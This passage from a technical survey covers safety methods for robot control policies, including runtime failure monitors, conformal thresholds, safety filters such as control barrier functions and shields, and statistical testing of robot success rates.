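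Developers can calculate the score from the model's inputs, its internal activations or its planned actions. For inputs, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations, so the difference serves as the score.

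*SAFE* (2025) trains a network with one or two layers on successful and failed runs to produce a failure score from a VLA's last-layer activations. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

Scores based on planned actions measure how much consecutive plans disagree. These plans overlap because many policies plan further ahead than they act. In tests in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), the VLA π0 planned 50 movements, carried out five and then planned again. If the old plan takes the gripper around a box on the left and the new one takes it around on the right, the policy may be failing. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) divides the disagreement by the speed of the movement, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work.

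### Unfamiliar, uncertain or failing

A score may measure whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the model is uncertain what to do, or whether the task is failing. The answers can differ:

| Situation | Unfamiliar input? | Uncertain model? | Failing task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot wipes up a spill with a green towel after training only on white and grey ones | yes | no | no |
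| The robot wavers over which block to stack first, then builds the tower | no | yes | no |
| In a familiar kitchen, the robot smoothly puts the cup on the wrong shelf | no | no | yes |

The green towel comes from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), where a two-armed robot usually failed with it but sometimes succeeded.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and failures matters. In simulation, two mobile robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs raised false alarms in all of these successes. A monitor that compared consecutive plans raised false alarms in only 7% of the successes and detected 99% of the failures.

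Uncertainty is also hard to measure. Three blocks can be stacked in six orders, so a competent policy may propose very different movements for the same picture. Römer and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the proposals instead of their spread. Entropy is low when the proposals form a few tight groups and high when they scatter.

A policy can also fail confidently. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss such failures, for example when a robot stops or does not follow its instruction. Sentinel, the monitor by Agia and colleagues, compares plans and also uses a general vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, comparing plans alone caught 44% of them, and the combination caught 93%.

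### Setting the threshold on successful runs

Suppose the developers accept a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. They record 99 successful runs that were not used to build the monitor and note the highest score in each. The conformal rule from the previous section sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. The 5% limit holds as long as new successful runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

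The rule requires at least 19 successful runs to limit the false alarm rate to 5%. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues each had ten successful runs for their real robots. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest score can only limit the false alarm rate to one in eleven, or 9%.

The guarantee is

P(alarm | the run succeeds) ≤ 5%,

and it places no limit on P(no alarm | the run fails). To see this, replace the score with one random number per run. The monitor still raises false alarms in at most 5% of successes, so the guarantee holds, but it also misses about 95% of failures. Limiting missed failures in the same way would require a sample of failed runs. Römer and colleagues avoid collecting one because it would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because the range of possible failures is vast. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that a robot near people can't rely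 on such a monitor alone.

If two monitors each have a 5% limit on their false-alarm rate and either can trigger the alarm, the limit for the pair rises to 10%. Requiring both to trigger it keeps the limit at 5%, but the pair then misses every failure that only one of them detects.

Scores also rise and fall naturally in the course of a task, so many monitors use a threshold that varies over time. This preserves the guarantee only if the developers calibrate the whole curve together. Setting each moment's threshold separately lets the false alarms add up. Römer and colleagues tried both, with nominal limits between 1% and 10%:

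| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole curve calibrated together | 72% | 16% |
| Each moment calibrated separately | 91% | 35% |

The main results use the separate version because it detects more failures and detects them earlier, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those results. The 16% also exceeds the nominal limits, but the tests included successes in unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

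### Detection rates and warning times

In the best result on a real robot, Sentinel monitored a mobile robot that pushed a chair to a target position. It caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Ten failures are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a monitor that catches only three quarters of failures would still catch all ten in about 6% of such tests.

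Other results are more modest. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, a two-armed robot folded towels and wiped up spills. The best methods for detecting its failures reached a balanced accuracy of about 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing gives 50%. Römer and colleagues reached 78% over five tasks, two of them on real robots.

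Papers in this field rarely report how many seconds before a failure the alarm was raised. Sentinel's alarms came 9.6 seconds after the start of the run on average, and those of Römer and colleagues came after 30% of the maximum duration. Calculating the warning time also requires knowing when the failure began. Ma and colleagues marked this moment by hand, frame by frame. They show two runs in which SAFE raised its alarm too early or too late, and attribute this to its training, which labels every moment of a failed run as failure, including the normal beginning. Seligmann and colleagues argue that any choice of this moment is arbitrary when a robot may drop an object and pick it up again.

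Run length can make a monitor look better than it is. In many simulations, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds but continues to the time limit if it fails. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found that a plain step counter perfectly separated successes from failures. Another monitor counted the steps since the arm last moved noticeably. It had a 98% chance of scoring a random failure higher than a random success over whole runs, but only a 64% chance when limited to the early part of each run.

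### Tasks outside the calibration data

VLAs are meant to handle tasks they weren't trained on, but monitors are weakest on these tasks. *SAFE* tested a Franka arm, a common research robot, on 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, and left three of the tasks out of the monitor's training. On those three, no method had more than a 64% chance of scoring a failure higher than a success. In simulation, SAFE's figure for unseen tasks was 78%.

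The limit on false alarms also becomes unreliable on a new task, because its runs aren't exchangeable with the recorded ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that calibrating on known tasks is nevertheless standard practice, since unseen tasks are by definition unavailable. In *SAFE*, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the limit for a similar monitor to 5%, it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on held-out tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to changes in images and wording. For now, a manufacturer who quotes a false-alarm rate should list the tasks it applies to.

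### Alarms that come too late

An alarm that comes too late for the robot to stop is useless, but a table of detection rates still counts it as a success. If the warehouse robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.1 metres to stop. With a person two metres ahead, it has 0.9 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, to take the picture, calculate the score and pass on the alarm before it must brake.

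The vision-language model in Sentinel took 14 seconds on average to answer, during which the warehouse robot would travel 21 metres. Agia and colleagues use it only to detect lack of progress, which is less urgent, and detect erratic movements by comparing plans. Comparing plans can also be slow, because it requires generating many alternative plans at each step. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* left this method out of its tests on real robot arms for this reason. In simulation, most of the method's alarms came after the average successful run would have finished.

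Seligmann and colleagues' method uses only the plan that the robot makes anyway, and it adds 1 to 3 milliseconds. However, they smooth the score heavily to avoid false alarms. Each new value makes up a tenth of the running average, so the score takes seven plans to reflect half of a sudden, lasting jump.

Saving the task may require an even earlier alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues stored the complete state of a simulation at regular intervals and restarted failed runs from each stored point. Only 14 of 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT contained a point from which simply continuing would probably succeed at least half the time, and the last such point in those runs typically came at step 44 of 220. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it is holding and pulls back, 33 runs contained such a point, and the last one typically came at step 64. The monitor that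 counts steps without movement raised its alarm much later, at step 133 on average.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can overwhelm operators. Suppose 50 warehouse robots make 1,000 deliveries an hour, of which 2% fail. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones an hour. An operator who gets a false alarm every 73 seconds will probably start dismissing alarms without looking, including the real ones. Reducing false alarms to about one an hour would require limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. That takes at least 999 successful runs for calibration and a higher alarm threshold, which causes the monitor to miss more failures.

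Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when a monitor is worth having if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. For an ideal monitor that recognises each failure immediately, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

p/(1 − p) × (time saved per failure) / (cost of a false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail. They express all costs in resets and value a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, p was 13.7%, stopping a failure at once saved 0.23 resets, and a false alarm cost 1.1 to 1.3, since the robot has to start again. The result is 2.8% to 3.3%. The monitor that counts steps without movement caught 88% of failures, but late, so it could afford only 1%. Its actual rate was 7.25%. In the two main settings, none of the monitors they tested was shown to be cheaper than never intervening.

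This calculation counts only time, which suits a simulated arm that can't break anything. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate alarm prevented that damage, the same reasoning would allow a false-alarm rate of about 13% to 16%. Where failures can injure people, many more false stops are acceptable, if stopping is safe.

### Fallbacks

A humanoid in mid-stride can't simply brake, as the warehouse robot usually can. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an immediate stop can also be hazardous when a robot is bearing a load or in contact with someone, and suggests a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task. A humanoid carrying a crate might finish its step, set the crate down and kneel. This takes seconds, so its monitor has to raise the alarm much earlier than a wheeled robot's would. It also requires working motors and a balance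 controller that doesn't depend on the model that has just failed. If the fault is in the motors or the power supply, the humanoid may have no safe fallback.

Asking a person doesn't remove this problem, because the robot has to stay safe until the person has understood the situation. The survey adds that operators provide little protection if they lack the information, time or authority to intervene.

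A fallback can also cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after many incidents, but here the decision relied on the same faulty perception.

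Even a fallback that looks harmless can make things worse. The scripted recovery helped OpenVLA-OFT in one experiment, but in another, where Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately disturbed the model's movements, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Developers therefore need to test a fallback from the states in which the alarms occur, with the same software version and faults.

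## Filtering unsafe actions before they are executed

A safety filter checks each of the policy's actions before it reaches the motors, and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. The filter deals only with these actions, so the policy can stay as it is, even if it is a VLA with billions of parameters that nobody can verify.

Safety filters allow only actions that keep the robot in a set of safe states defined by the engineer, such as all positions at least one metre from any person. The filter has to check that the robot can stay in this set after the action, as well as that it is in the set now. For example, a robot driving at full speed towards a person 1.01 metres away is still in the set but is about to leave it.

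### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures the distance to the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The filter requires at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a gain that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside the set and always meets this condition never leaves it.

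Suppose the warehouse robot is 2 metres from a person standing still, the minimum distance is 1 metre, and the gain is 1 per second. If d is the distance in metres, h = d − 1, which is currently 1. Driving straight at the person at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −1, or v ≤ 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter cuts it to 1 m/s. The limit drops to 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres and 0.1 m/s at 1.1 metres. A robot that always drives at the limit is 1 + e⁻ᵗ metres away after t seconds, which approaches 1 metre but never falls below it.

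A robot that can also steer usually has many actions that meet the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal u₀ by minimising ‖u − u₀‖² over all permitted actions u. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

The filter needs a model of how h changes, which depends on people's movements as well as the robot's. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.6 m/s, h falls at the rate v + 0.6, and the robot's speed limit at 2 metres is only 0.4 m/s.

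The filter also needs an accurate distance. Suppose the person is standing still again, but the detector places them 0.35 metres too far away, which is the error bound from the earlier example of conformal prediction. The true distance is 2 metres, but the filter uses 2.35 metres and permits 1.35 m/s. After t seconds, the true distance is 0.65 + 1.35e⁻ᵗ metres, which falls below 1 metre after 1.35 seconds and approaches 0.65 metres. The calculated h stays positive, so the robot's log contains no violation.

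The engineer can account for the error by setting the barrier to h = d − 1.35, where d is the measured distance. At a measured 2.35 metres, the limit is 1 m/s again, and the true distance stays above 1 metre as long as the error is at most 0.35 metres. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) mentions barrier functions that allow for bounded errors in this way. However, the robot stops 1.7 metres away when the detector underestimates the distance by 0.35 metres. The guarantee also depends on the error bound, which held for 99% of encounters in the earlier example.

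### Reachability, backup controllers and shields

The barrier example assumed that the robot can change its speed instantly, but the warehouse robot needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. If it is moving at that speed 2 metres from the person, full braking stops it 0.875 metres from them. At 2 metres it hasn't yet broken the rule, but it will break it unless it can swerve.

Reachability analysis finds all states from which failure is unavoidable. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the equation behind it:

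V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows from action a in state s. V is the smallest value that h takes if the robot does its best from now on. In the example, V = 2 − 1.125 − 1 = −0.125 metres, and a negative value means that the robot can't avoid failure. A filter based on V leaves the policy alone while V is above a small threshold, then takes over with the action that keeps V highest. It interferes later than a typical barrier function.

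Calculating V for every state is difficult. If each variable is divided into 100 steps, a system described by distance and speed has 10,000 states, but an arm described by the positions and speeds of its seven joints has 10²⁸. Classical reachability methods therefore suit systems with few variables, a known model of their motion and a precise list of failure states.

A backup controller reduces the work by considering only one emergency response. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a version in which software predicts the outcome of the policy's next few actions. If the predicted probability of failure is low enough, the robot executes them. Otherwise it switches to a plan designed in advance. For the warehouse robot, this could be full braking in a straight line. The backup doesn't need to deliver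 goods well, so it can be simple enough to verify. But the robot has to switch while the backup still works, which at 1.5 m/s means when it is at least 2.125 metres from the person.

A shield blocks actions that would break a written rule and substitutes permitted ones. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a shield called Safety Chip, which translates plain-language rules into temporal logic and blocks a language model's proposed steps if they would violate those rules.

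| Method | What it needs to know besides the current state | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | The margin h and how each action changes it | Gradually, as the margin shrinks |
| Reachability analysis | A model of all possible motion and the full set of failure states | Shortly before failure becomes unavoidable |
| Backup controller | The likely result of the planned actions, and a backup that works from there | When the predicted risk is too high |
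| Shield | Written rules and a permitted alternative | When an action breaks a rule |

### A small verified network behind a large model

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) combines a shield with formal verification. Its design, FEARL, splits the policy in two. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety network receives these numbers and the readings of a safety sensor, such as a laser scanner, and selects the action. This network has two layers of 32 neurons, which makes it small enough for a verifier to check.

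The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings. In the indoor task, the scanner measures the distance in 11 directions across the front of the robot. One of the five rules forbids "forward" when the three middle distances are 20 centimetres or less. The robot moves at most 6 centimetres per step, which leaves it room to stop. The verifier checks whether the safety network obeys the rule for every combination of numbers that the large model could pass on. If it does, the network will obey the rule even when the large model has completely misread the image.

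The safety network doesn't obey the rules everywhere, so the verifier divides its inputs into a certified region and the rest. In the certified region, the robot executes the chosen action without a further check. Outside it, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested this in simulation, with the following results in per cent:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Actions replaced |
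|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a disc in a square | 99.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9 | 73.1 / 71.3 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2 | 80.1 / 68.2 | 2.7 / 0.0 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7 | 89.6 / 87.2 | 1.6 / 0.0 | 0.74 |

The shield prevented all violations. It replaced only about one action in 90, but the VLA's success rate still fell by 12 percentage points. A safe replacement may be useless for the task. The VLA version also needed nine times as many replacements as the custom model, despite its larger certified share. This is possible because the certified share measures the volume of possible inputs, while the number of replacements depends on where the robot goes.

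The certificate is probabilistic because the verifier, ε-ProVe, uses random samples to decide which regions are safe. In the simulated tasks, its settings aim for 99.99% confidence that violations make up at most 0.5% of the certified volume. In that 0.5%, a forbidden action would reach the motors unchecked. The share of steps with a violation could be higher than 0.5%, because the robot visits some states more often than others. To bound that share, Corsi and colleagues multiply by how densely the robot's states cluster. If the robot visits its most frequent states 20 times as often as it would if its visits were spread evenly, the bound for the custom indoor model is 0.5% × 20 × 78.9%, or about 8% of steps. The zero violations in the table are therefore a test result, much stronger than what the certificate guarantees.

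They also ran an indoor version on a real wheeled robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, for 18 episodes. With the shield, collisions fell from 27.8% of episodes to none, and the success rate stayed at 61.1%. The result is encouraging, but a robot that collides in 15% of episodes would still get through 18 without a collision about one time in twenty. In one run the position tracker gave a wrong location and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided the obstacles because the shield uses only the laser scanner.

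That makes the scanner's errors more important. At a distance of 20 centimetres, neighbouring directions are about 6 centimetres apart, so a thin table leg can stand between them undetected. If the scanner gets no valid reading in a direction, the software enters the maximum of 3 metres. A surface that returns no signal then counts as free space, and the verified network may select "forward", which is correct for the input it received.

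### Filters for existing VLAs

FEARL requires training a policy around the safety network. AEGIS, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, attaches a barrier function to a finished VLA instead. It gets the geometry of the obstacle from cameras:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector draws a box around it in the image.
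3. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into 3D points. The software discards the 20% farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. Correcting an action takes about 0.36 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task success improved because, without the filter, the VLA often knocked over objects that then got in its way.

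Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the software has assessed the scene correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The third step can leave part of the obstacle outside its ellipsoid, because some of the discarded points may belong to the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to wrongly identified or badly located obstacles, to the removal of too many points, and to the rest of the arm, which the barrier doesn't cover.

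Later filters address these gaps. Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and follows a moving obstacle by tracking points in the image. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, which uses the VLA's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the image) to find the object the robot is reaching for. KNOWS treats everything else as an obstacle and updates all positions 20 times a second.

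*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need to identify obstacles. It uses depth sensors to mark the cells of a 3D grid as occupied or free. It then solves Poisson's equation over the free cells to get a smooth function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. The filter applies the barrier condition to several hundred points on the arm and on any object it holds. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of these points so that no obstacle can slip between the points.

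All four filters have results with π0.5 in simulation, given here in per cent:

| Filter | Parts covered | Obstacles | Collisions without / with filter | Success without / with filter | Success without collision, without / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | gripper | fixed | 82.9 / 31.1 | 57.8 / 67.5 | – |
| Five-ellipsoid filter | gripper, wrist, forearm | mostly moving | 65.6 / 27.3 | 62.9 / 61.4 | 29.4 / 50.4 |
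| KNOWS | gripper | moving | 76.3 / 26.9 | 69.4 / 69.1 | 21.4 / 55.8 |
| VLPSA | whole arm, held object | fixed | 76.9 / 8.8 | 49.1 / 55.5 | 18.3 / 52.1 |

The filters can't be ranked by comparing the rows, because the obstacles and the definition of a collision differ. Wilkinson and colleagues tested AEGIS under their own conditions, where it collided in 27.0% of runs, compared with 8.8% for VLPSA. Yet AEGIS completed 54.4% of the tasks without a collision, about the same as VLPSA. So in many of the runs where VLPSA avoided a collision that AEGIS would have had, the robot failed the task. Without points on the held object, VLPSA's collision rate rose to 23.3%.

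Updating obstacle positions matters when the obstacles move. Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received exact obstacle positions at the start and never updated them. With moving obstacles, that filter collided in 70.8% of runs, hardly better than no filter. With fixed obstacles, it collided in 20.8% of runs, compared with 27.4% for KNOWS.

There is less evidence from real robots. Agarwal's robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues showed an arm completing a task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. They point out that an obstacle can move too fast for the sensors to follow, or can leave the arm no way to avoid it within its speed limits.

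When no action meets all the conditions, KNOWS stops the arm. Agarwal's filter instead executes the policy's original action, so its protection can lapse when the robot has the least room to move. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

### What a filter does to the policy

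A filter can push the robot into positions that the policy never saw in training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real arm with an obstacle in its direct path. They trained π0.5 on equal numbers of demonstrations of different kinds and ran each version 20 times per task:

| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without collision | Success, sponge into basket | Success, closing a drawer |
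|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | no | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Direct path | yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacles in the way | yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Different ways around an obstacle | yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

With ordinary training data, the filter kept the robot safe but left it almost useless. Training on varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, apparently because the policy learned to continue from places off the direct path. The filter was still needed. Without it, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. Because a filter can lower a policy's success rate, a manufacturer who adds one to an existing policy has to measure that rate again.

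### Filters in learned state spaces

For many hazards nobody can write down h. For example, there is no simple formula for whether rice is about to spill from a bottle. Researchers therefore train a world model, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions change that state. A classifier marks the latent states that count as failures. The software then solves the reachability equation approximately, using the world model's predictions instead of a physical model. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can specify a different failure at run time by supplying an image of it.

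Such a filter can't prevent a failure that its latent state doesn't represent. Kim and colleagues had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With an infrared camera as well as an ordinary one, it did so in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed in 85% of trials, because the images hardly reveal the temperature. In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle filled with rice, and the camera images showed a spill only once it had happened. The camera-only model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Adding a touch sensor reduced this to a single sequence.

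*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses this loss of information to derive a lower bound on the share of safe actions a filter must refuse. If compression makes 30% of the safe moments in the recordings indistinguishable from dangerous ones, a filter that refuses every recorded dangerous action must also refuse at least those 30% of safe ones.

The predictions can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that an optimistic world model makes the filter overconfident, so it intervenes too late. The paper proposes comparing predictions with what happens, using adaptive conformal prediction to put an uncertainty range around the latent state, and acting on the worst value in that range.

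A learned filter can be unreliable even with perfect perception. Tabbara and colleagues trained one to follow written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In a block-moving task, it reduced collisions from 76% to 46% with camera images. It did no better when given the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so the remaining collisions in that second test can't come from perception. Approximation errors in the learned V are one likely cause, since an exact solution would prevent every avoidable collision. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes latent filters as empirical safeguards without strict analytic guarantees.

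### Hazards that depend on meaning

Corsi and colleagues give a cup at the edge of a table as a case that FEARL can't handle, because recognising the danger requires understanding the scene. The cup touches nothing it shouldn't, and no distance sensor registers a problem. The same movement can also be harmless or dangerous depending on the objects. For example, a robot can safely carry a toy cube over a laptop, but not a full cup of coffee.

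*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to turn such knowledge into geometry. The model first decides whether to refuse the task, as with putting a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it lists pairs of objects and a relation to avoid, for example "cup, laptop, avoid above". Software then finds the laptop in 3D, extends its shape upwards into a pillar and smooths the result into a field that a filter can use like any other obstacle. The five available relations are above, below, inside, between and collision, none of which directly expresses "too near the edge".

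The method's weak point is that if the model misses a hazard, no pillar exists and the filter lets the coffee pass over the laptop. With this method, GPT-6 missed 3.8% of hazards, GPT-4o 7.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 0.7%, but wrongly rejected 10.9% of tasks. It seems harder to judge from an image whether something has already gone wrong. Tabbara and colleagues gave eleven vision-language models images from simulated runs, and the most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures.

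People can also state the rules themselves. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a system for mobile robots that fits free-form instructions to predefined templates, locates the objects they mention and enforces the resulting limits. This approach only addresses hazards that someone has mentioned.

### The action given the state

Agarwal's tests show how much protection is lost at each stage between the world and the filter. In one condition, the obstacle moved 30 centimetres away from its starting position during the run:

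| Information available to the filter | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Camera-based shape, tracked motion | 22.4% |
| Camera-based shape, true motion | 20.2% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.4% |

The reasons the last row is well above zero also lie outside the barrier condition. The elbow and upper arm had no ellipsoids, the joints didn't move exactly as the filter's model predicted, and the test counted any case where the obstacle moved more than a millimetre. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the filter protected that object instead.

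The proof that an action is safe assumes that the filter was given the correct state of the robot and its surroundings, and that they move as its model predicts. The first assumption is easier to justify when a sensor directly measures the quantity in the safety rule, as a laser scanner measures distance. If the rule depends on recognising a person or a full cup, the recognition network's errors carry over to the filter. The safety argument for the whole robot needs to address whether a sensor is dependable enough for a safety function.

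## Measuring performance with statistical confidence

A safety filter can keep a robot from hitting people, but developers still have to run trials to measure how often the complete robot does its job. The share of trials that succeed can differ a lot from the true success rate, the rate the robot would reach over infinitely many trials in the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges include the true rate at least 95% of the time.

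### What a few trials support

If a robot arm's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding in all of 20 trials is p²⁰. An arm with p = 0.832 would do this in about one in 40 sets of 20 trials, because 0.832²⁰ = 0.025. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives 83.2% as the lower end of the 95% interval after 20 successes in 20 trials. The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Someone who needs only a lower limit can allow the whole 5% at the lower end, which gives a limit of 86.1% after 20 perfect trials and 94.2% after 50.

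Many robot experiments consist of ten trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate for every possible number of successes in ten trials. The interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes, 60% to 98% for nine, and 24% to 76% for five.

Comparing two policies takes far more trials. According to Gao and colleagues, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 trials per policy. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Telling 65% from 70% takes almost four times as many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) mentions a comparison with 20 trials per policy, in which an 18-point lead still left more than a 10% chance that the leading policy was the worse one. It also cites a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) that many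 robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". The team's standard is 50 trials on real robots and 200 in simulation for each combination of task, policy and condition, in random order and with testers who don't know which policy is running.

All these figures assume independent trials drawn from the conditions that the claim covers. If an arm succeeds in all 20 runs on each of ten objects, and the 200 trials are independent, the lower bound on its success rate is 98.2%. But if success depends entirely on the object, the tester has only ten independent results, and the lower bound for a new object is 69.2%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also notes that, for unseen objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of runs. Trials can also resemble each other because they share an operator, a camera position or a building. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) acknowledges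 that its overall results pool trials from different tasks, which treats their outcomes as exchangeable rather than strictly independent and identically distributed.

### Rare failures

If a safety function fails dangerously λ times per hour on average, the chance of T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT = 3. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per million hours, the highest rate allowed at performance level d, a manufacturer therefore needs three million hours without a failure. This would take one robot 342 years, or a fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock about four months. One failure in that time raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. A software update may reset the count to zero, because the earlier hours were recorded with different software.

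The same arithmetic applies to single runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure probability below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. The paper therefore combines sampling with symbolic analysis. If the analysis determines the outcome for all inputs except a remainder with a total probability below one in a billion, no further runs are necessary. This requires knowing how likely each input is, which is realistic for some programs but hardly for one that processes images from a warehouse camera.

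*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) splits the rare event into two more common ones. The software must mispredict a person's movement, and the robot must touch the person while its safety check approves the movement. The researchers bound the first probability on a test set, and the second by replaying the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot and counting the contacts. If each bound is one in a thousand, their product is one in a million per prediction, and establishing it takes thousands of samples instead of millions. Multiplying by the number of predictions per hour gives an hourly rate.

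The random placement is the weak point, because a robot arm may block the camera's view of a person next to it, so predictions may fail most often where contact is most likely. The paper notes that the chosen positions should match real use. The replays also reuse the same failed predictions, so thousands of replays may include only a few distinct failures.

### Stopping early

Testers would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculate how many trials show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time:

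| Failures observed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

They suggest adding trials as long as a pass still looks feasible. But each number in the table is valid only if the tester fixes it in advance. Suppose a tester stops after 45 perfect trials but continues to 77 if there has been one failure. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time then passes in 14.5% of such tests instead of 10%, and every further extension raises that percentage.

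Sequential tests avoid this error by design. In March 2026, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, presented N-SCORE, which compares a new policy with an old one. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The stake X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the tester updates it:

X_new = X_old · (1 + ξ·(r₁ − r₀)).

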